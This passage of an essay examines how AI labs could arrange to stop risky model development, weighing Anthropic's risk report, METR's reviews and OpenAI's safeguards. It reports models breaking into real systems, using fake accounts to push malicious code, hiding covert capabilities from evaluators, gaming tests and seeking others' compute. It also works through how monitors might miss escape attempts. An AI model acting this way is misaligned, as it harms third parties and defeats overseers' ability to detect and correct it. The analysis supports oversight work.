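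How much a lab loses by pausing depends heavily on what other companies do. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its pause puts it at a competitive disadvantage, and argues that a lab holding back alone can lose ground. In August OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, saw no need to follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. A month later Anthropic acknowledged that its audits had given no warning of how misaligned one of its models was, so its confidence in August looks misplaced. It has since suspended some training that it didn't consider essential.

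In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its safety rules saying that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. The provision has some logic, since holding back prevents less harm if the same danger is already available elsewhere. But such a rule lets the least careful company influence when the others stop.

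Each company would lose less by stopping if a shared rule made its competitors stop too, but companies can't simply agree on one. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Governments could impose a rule, but in the week of the September pause President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China and meant to stay ahead. China's leaders could order all their counties to stop a pilot, so they never had to worry that one would be ruined by stopping before its neighbours did, but no authority can order every AI developer to stop.

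### What to settle before the trial begins

The people running a trial can most easily arrange how to stop it before anyone has grown used to what is being tested. Three arrangements are useful, and they can be adopted together.

#### An expiry date

If a trial has an expiry date, it ends by default, so its supporters have to win a decision to continue it rather than its critics having to win one to stop it. In Fernandez and Rodrik's example, an expiry date would shift this burden to supporters, but people would still be uncertain about who gains.

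China has used such dates for rural land reform. In February 2015 the legislature suspended parts of two land laws in 33 places for two years, as *Institutionalized trial and error* describes. Near the deadline, local governments asked for longer, and the legislature twice granted another year. The trial ran past its original end date, but the government had to go back to the legislature to ask for more time, which never happened with the property tax. In 2019 the legislature amended the land law to make some of the trial's changes permanent.

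An AI developer could announce a retirement date when it releases a model, so that customers know from the start that they will have to switch. Limiting extensions in advance, for example to one, and requiring a published reason for any extension would help. But a retirement date does little to protect against sudden danger, because a model can do serious harm long before it is due to retire.

#### A stopping rule

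A stopping rule specifies which result will end a trial. Medical researchers have long used such rules. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (2002) reports on an American trial of hormone treatment, with more than 16,000 participants, that ended in 2002, about three years early. After an average of 5.2 years, the number of breast cancers had crossed a limit the researchers had set beforehand, and an independent board recommended stopping. Many doctors had believed in the treatment, and without the limit they could have argued for waiting until the evidence was clearer.

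The limit has to allow for repeated checking. Suppose researchers check the accumulating results ten times, each time using a threshold that a harmless treatment would cross 5% of the time by chance. The probability of at least one false alarm is then about 19%. Researchers running medical trials usually deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at the early checks. AI developers can often accept more false alarms, because pausing a research run for an hour does little harm compared with letting a dangerous one continue, but they would need a stricter threshold for withdrawing a widely used model.

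Writing the stopping rule down beforehand matters most when the result is only slightly bad. Almost anyone would stop after a disaster, but if a model does a little worse than its predecessor on two tests, people who want to release it will argue that those tests are unimportant. If a developer publishes the threshold before running the tests, outsiders can at least see whether it changed later.

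#### Somebody who doesn't gain from continuing

Rules need a person or body to apply them, and that person's or body's interests affect the decision even if everyone is honest. Suppose continuing with a model is worth 10 to its developer. If the model has a serious fault, it will cause damage of 100, and the developer will bear only 20 of that. A developer that considers only its own interests will continue unless the chance of a fault is above 50%. Someone who counts all the damage will stop if the chance is above 10%. If the chance is between 10% and 50%, they will disagree about whether to stop, even though they agree about the evidence.

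OpenAI decided for itself when to begin and end each of its pauses. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This would be useful because somebody would have to write down the assumptions that an incident might disprove. It would be a stronger safeguard if someone outside the research team had to approve the document before the run could continue, and could refuse without risking a bonus or a career.

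Someone independent, who gains nothing from a trial, may stop a good one too soon, particularly if people will blame them for an accident but never thank them for a benefit. China's air traffic controllers, for example, hesitated to use airspace that had been opened to them. The person who can stop a trial should therefore have to explain their decision, whether they stop it or let it continue.

That explanation should be public where that is safe. Publishing it would preserve the kind of lesson China lost when its failed pilots faded away, and let other developers check whether their own models have the same fault.

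## Judging a current alignment programme

The same six questions can be asked of a real company: whether its failures would show, whether people could survive them, whether its tests match how its models are used, whether it waits for slow effects, whether its steps are small, and whether it can stop. Anthropic is a good company to start with because it has published a long argument that the risk from its models is low and has let outsiders publish their disagreements. OpenAI is a useful comparison because it has faced similar problems.

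### Anthropic's case and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the models the company had on July 15. One of them, which Anthropic calls Model 2, was for internal use only and somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic assessed the risk that a model would use its access to an organisation's systems to do lasting damage, for example by altering the results of safety research. It rated this risk low, up from very low in its previous report.

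The argument has eight claims, and most of the others depend on the first, which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably can't plan or act against their overseers without leaving evidence. If that is true, the lack of evidence of severe misalignment is reassuring. Anthropic then argues that the misalignment it knows about does little harm, that severe misalignment across many situations would probably have come to light, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from anything its tests had missed. It had reasoned similarly about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had seen that model misbehave to finish difficult tasks, but did not believe it had dangerous goals of its own.

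Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed each claim. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company accepts that many of the others would fail if the first were false. He thinks the first is probably true for now, but he distrusts the evidence for it, much of which comes from evaluations. A model with covert capabilities might use them to keep evaluators from discovering them.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed the same part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk in July was probably low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".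 Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A clean result is weak evidence of low risk if the methods would often give one even when the risk is high. Suppose the initial chance of high risk is 10%, and the methods raise a false alarm in 5% of low-risk cases. Getting no warning then lowers the chance of high risk to about 1.2% if the methods detect 90% of high-risk cases, but only to about 7.6% if they detect 30%.

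Jurkovic and colleagues call METR's review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions.

METR had reached a similar conclusion about a different risk in the spring. It agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this (METR, 2026). It relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

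### Would failures show?

Many failures become visible, but some only late or by luck. Anthropic's models may have had unintended internet access in about 141,000 test runs, and Mowshowitz points out that the company noticed only after events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Its first search missed some transcripts, including those of a break-in from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company also took eleven months to notice a gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse.

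Anthropic's argument about monitoring relies partly on the assumption that a model attempting serious harm would probably have to try several times, so the monitors would need to catch it only once. If they have a 20% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, they have an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten. If they have a 1% chance of catching each attempt, that falls to under 10%. The attempts may also not be independent, since a model that has found a blind spot can keep using it.

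Anthropic evaluates its own monitors, but a blind trial would be more convincing. Outsiders could plant harmful behaviour in the company's ordinary traffic without warning the monitoring team, then publish how much of it the team caught. A high catch rate would resolve much of METR's doubt. If the team missed most of the planted behaviour, Anthropic could no longer treat a log with no harmful behaviour in it as good evidence of alignment.

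### Could the failures be survived?

METR's judgement suggests that people could have survived the failures of the July models, though mainly because those models had limited abilities. Anthropic treats two threats as irreversible: a model copying itself to outside computers, and a model continuing to run inside the company without permission. It expects that it would probably detect and contain both. Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing, especially for an escaped model, and sees no reason to presume that Model 2 would do little harm if it escaped.

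The argument from repetition is weaker here, because catching the model after it has succeeded may be too late. Suppose monitors catch 20% of escape attempts and shut the model down for good when they do, while 10% of the attempts they miss succeed, which is 8% of all attempts. A model that keeps trying will escape before anyone catches it about 29% of the time (0.08 / (0.20 + 0.08)).

The incidents so far have been recoverable, perhaps partly by chance. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August and was about to join METR, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that Anthropic was partly lucky not to have had an incident as severe as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

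The protection that comes from limited ability is also temporary. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is fairly safe whatever its motives, but its successor may not be. On November 24 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

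OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Anthropic is right about internal use, since a model doesn't need customers to attack an outside system or interfere with research. The employees have seen models that the July assessment didn't cover, so their doubts are a good reason not to apply METR's conclusion to those models. However, their doubts are not a measurement, and outsiders can't tell how widely staff share them.

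To show that a failure of its newer models would be survivable, a company could give an outside team a copy of its strongest model and ask the team to get the model out of a realistic but isolated copy of the company's systems. It would be encouraging if a well-equipped team tried repeatedly and never succeeded, but a single success would show that the company could no longer count on containment, even if the model had never tried to escape on its own.

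### Do the tests match use?

OpenAI has fairly good evidence about how its models behave in ordinary chat, where deployment simulation lets it compare forecasts with what users later experience. OpenAI and Anthropic both have much weaker evidence about long, unsupervised work, and Anthropic's audits did not predict how Mythos 5 would behave when it broke into real systems.

In its own tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious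 code.

Newer models behaved better in later tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. Only the first explanation gives reason to expect better behaviour in real use. If the improvement disappeared when testers removed the clues that reveal a test, the better scores would be weak evidence of how the models behave outside one.

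Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its risk report. In a review included in the report, Claude raised the concern that training may have fitted the models to Anthropic's alignment tests. Mowshowitz shares this concern because a company that knows what it will measure is likely to manage its models with those measurements in mind.

### Are slow effects awaited?

There is little public evidence that either company waits for slow effects. Some of the dangers in Anthropic's report would take at least one generation of models to appear. For instance, a model could leave a back door in code for a later model to use, or corrupt the data that later models train on. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic repeatedly exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure during training. This can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good to a grader, and the damage might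 become obvious only when a more capable model could use that habit to deceive people.

Even the review process lags behind development. METR published its misalignment review 97 days after July 15, the date the risk report describes, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in the meantime. AISI published its account of Mythos 5's behaviour on August 4, and Anthropic's full assessment followed 80 days later. METR's review used only the August report, so it did not consider that assessment or the one Anthropic had published in September.

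Anthropic could use its best current tools to examine code and training data that its models produced a year ago. Finding nothing would be some evidence that the earlier models had done no hidden damage. Even one deliberate back door would undermine the claim that its models can't act covertly. Slow effects on users would need separate studies, because the risk report covers only catastrophic harm.

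### Are the steps small?

The steps are probably getting larger, though their apparent size depends on the measure. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general index, which he equates to about a month of progress. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. The second comparison may matter more for a company that uses its models to build their successors.

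ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that the company is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year. Unless it also checks its models twice as often, each step between checks will be twice as large.

Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research, and it did not consider it crossed in July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had also revised the threshold's definition since its previous report, and its best task-based tests had become too easy to measure further progress. The new definition may be better worded, but Mowshowitz expects companies to adjust or get round a threshold whenever a model crosses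 it without seeming dangerous. He would rather they kept to it even when that seemed silly.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on the pace of development, but neither company has shown outsiders that its own steps are small enough to check. To show this, a company would have to choose a measure and set a limit before training a model, let an outsider measure the model, and accept the result. If the company deployed a model that exceeded the agreed limit, that would be strong evidence against its promises.

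### Can the developer stop?

Both companies can stop research, and OpenAI has held back a model that was nearly ready for sale. It is less clear who could make either company stop if its leaders wanted to continue.

In November, OpenAI divided its safeguards into three stages. It contains models in restricted environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely before and during staff use, and guards against misuse and misalignment on a large scale after release. A model has to pass a review before it moves to the next stage, so the company has two points at which it can stop, the first before employees have begun to depend on the model.

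The reviews are supposed to draw on safety cases, but OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A review might therefore approve a model based on an argument that OpenAI knows is incomplete.

Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees these decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its safety rules by August 2026, so this procedure may change. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models in public use but only in some cases to models used inside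 the company, where many of the recent failures occurred.

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy drops the company's promises to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised this change and complained that another Anthropic framework has no binding rules for internal use. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defends both documents as necessary for flexibility and lists sacrifices the company has made for safety. He also argues that Anthropic has much more influence over the rest of the industry while it is at the frontier.

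Amodei may be right about influence, but the same argument applies against almost any long pause, because a company that stops for long enough will lose its place at the frontier. Anthropic's willingness to stop would be more credible if the company published a stopping rule that someone outside its management could enforce. Shelving a model that was already speeding up the company's own research would also be good evidence.

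### Who chooses the tests and reads the results

Both companies choose most of their own tests and are the first to interpret the results. For example, when OpenAI replayed its long-running model's failures, its safeguards missed some actions, and OpenAI itself rated their severity. It gave a low rating to one in which the model had tried, without good reason, to access computing resources that belonged to other employees. The attempt failed and the rating may be fair, but an outsider might have rated it differently.

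AI models review some of the transcripts. When Anthropic searched its records for break-ins, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, more than people could have read. But a reviewer that shares the faults of the model it is checking may excuse them.

In October and November, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give outside evaluators more access. Anthropic announced its terms in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI did so in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

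| Evaluators | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access much like employees' | Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | A secure environment on site, within an agreed scope | Independent publication, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

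Anthropic makes a real concession by losing the veto, which it had over METR's October review, but redaction can still remove a great deal. The company had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern, and METR could describe the important redactions in general terms. Readers still have to take METR's interpretation largely on trust, although METR says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways.

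Outside evaluators can correct a company's mistakes in handling evidence. METR found in the spring that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no", and expected the company to revise its report after the review. Evaluators can also ask for records that nobody inside the company has looked at closely, which is how the January break-in was discovered. They can also publish a less favourable reading of the evidence, as METR did in October.

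Auditors can't use evidence that no one has collected. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that companies' safety claims are mostly too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. She wants investigators to work more like scientists, looking for new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible so that others can judge both the company and the investigators.

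Evaluators also cannot order a company to stop. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, lacks independence and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges thinks these ties would probably disqualify METR under the rules for financial auditors.

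The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer. The criticism of its independence is fair as a warning, but METR has published conclusions that Anthropic had reason to dislike, and people who understand these systems well have often worked with those who build them. Benton's move from Anthropic to METR brings useful knowledge but also adds another tie between the two organisations. OpenAI's arrangements include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may help. Using several evaluators also makes it harder for one friendly reviewer to decide the outcome.

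Evaluators would be a stronger check if they could choose some of the tests without telling the company in advance. A law could require such tests and give a public authority the power to act on the results. Until then, an evaluator who finds something alarming has to persuade the company to respond or the public to pressure it.
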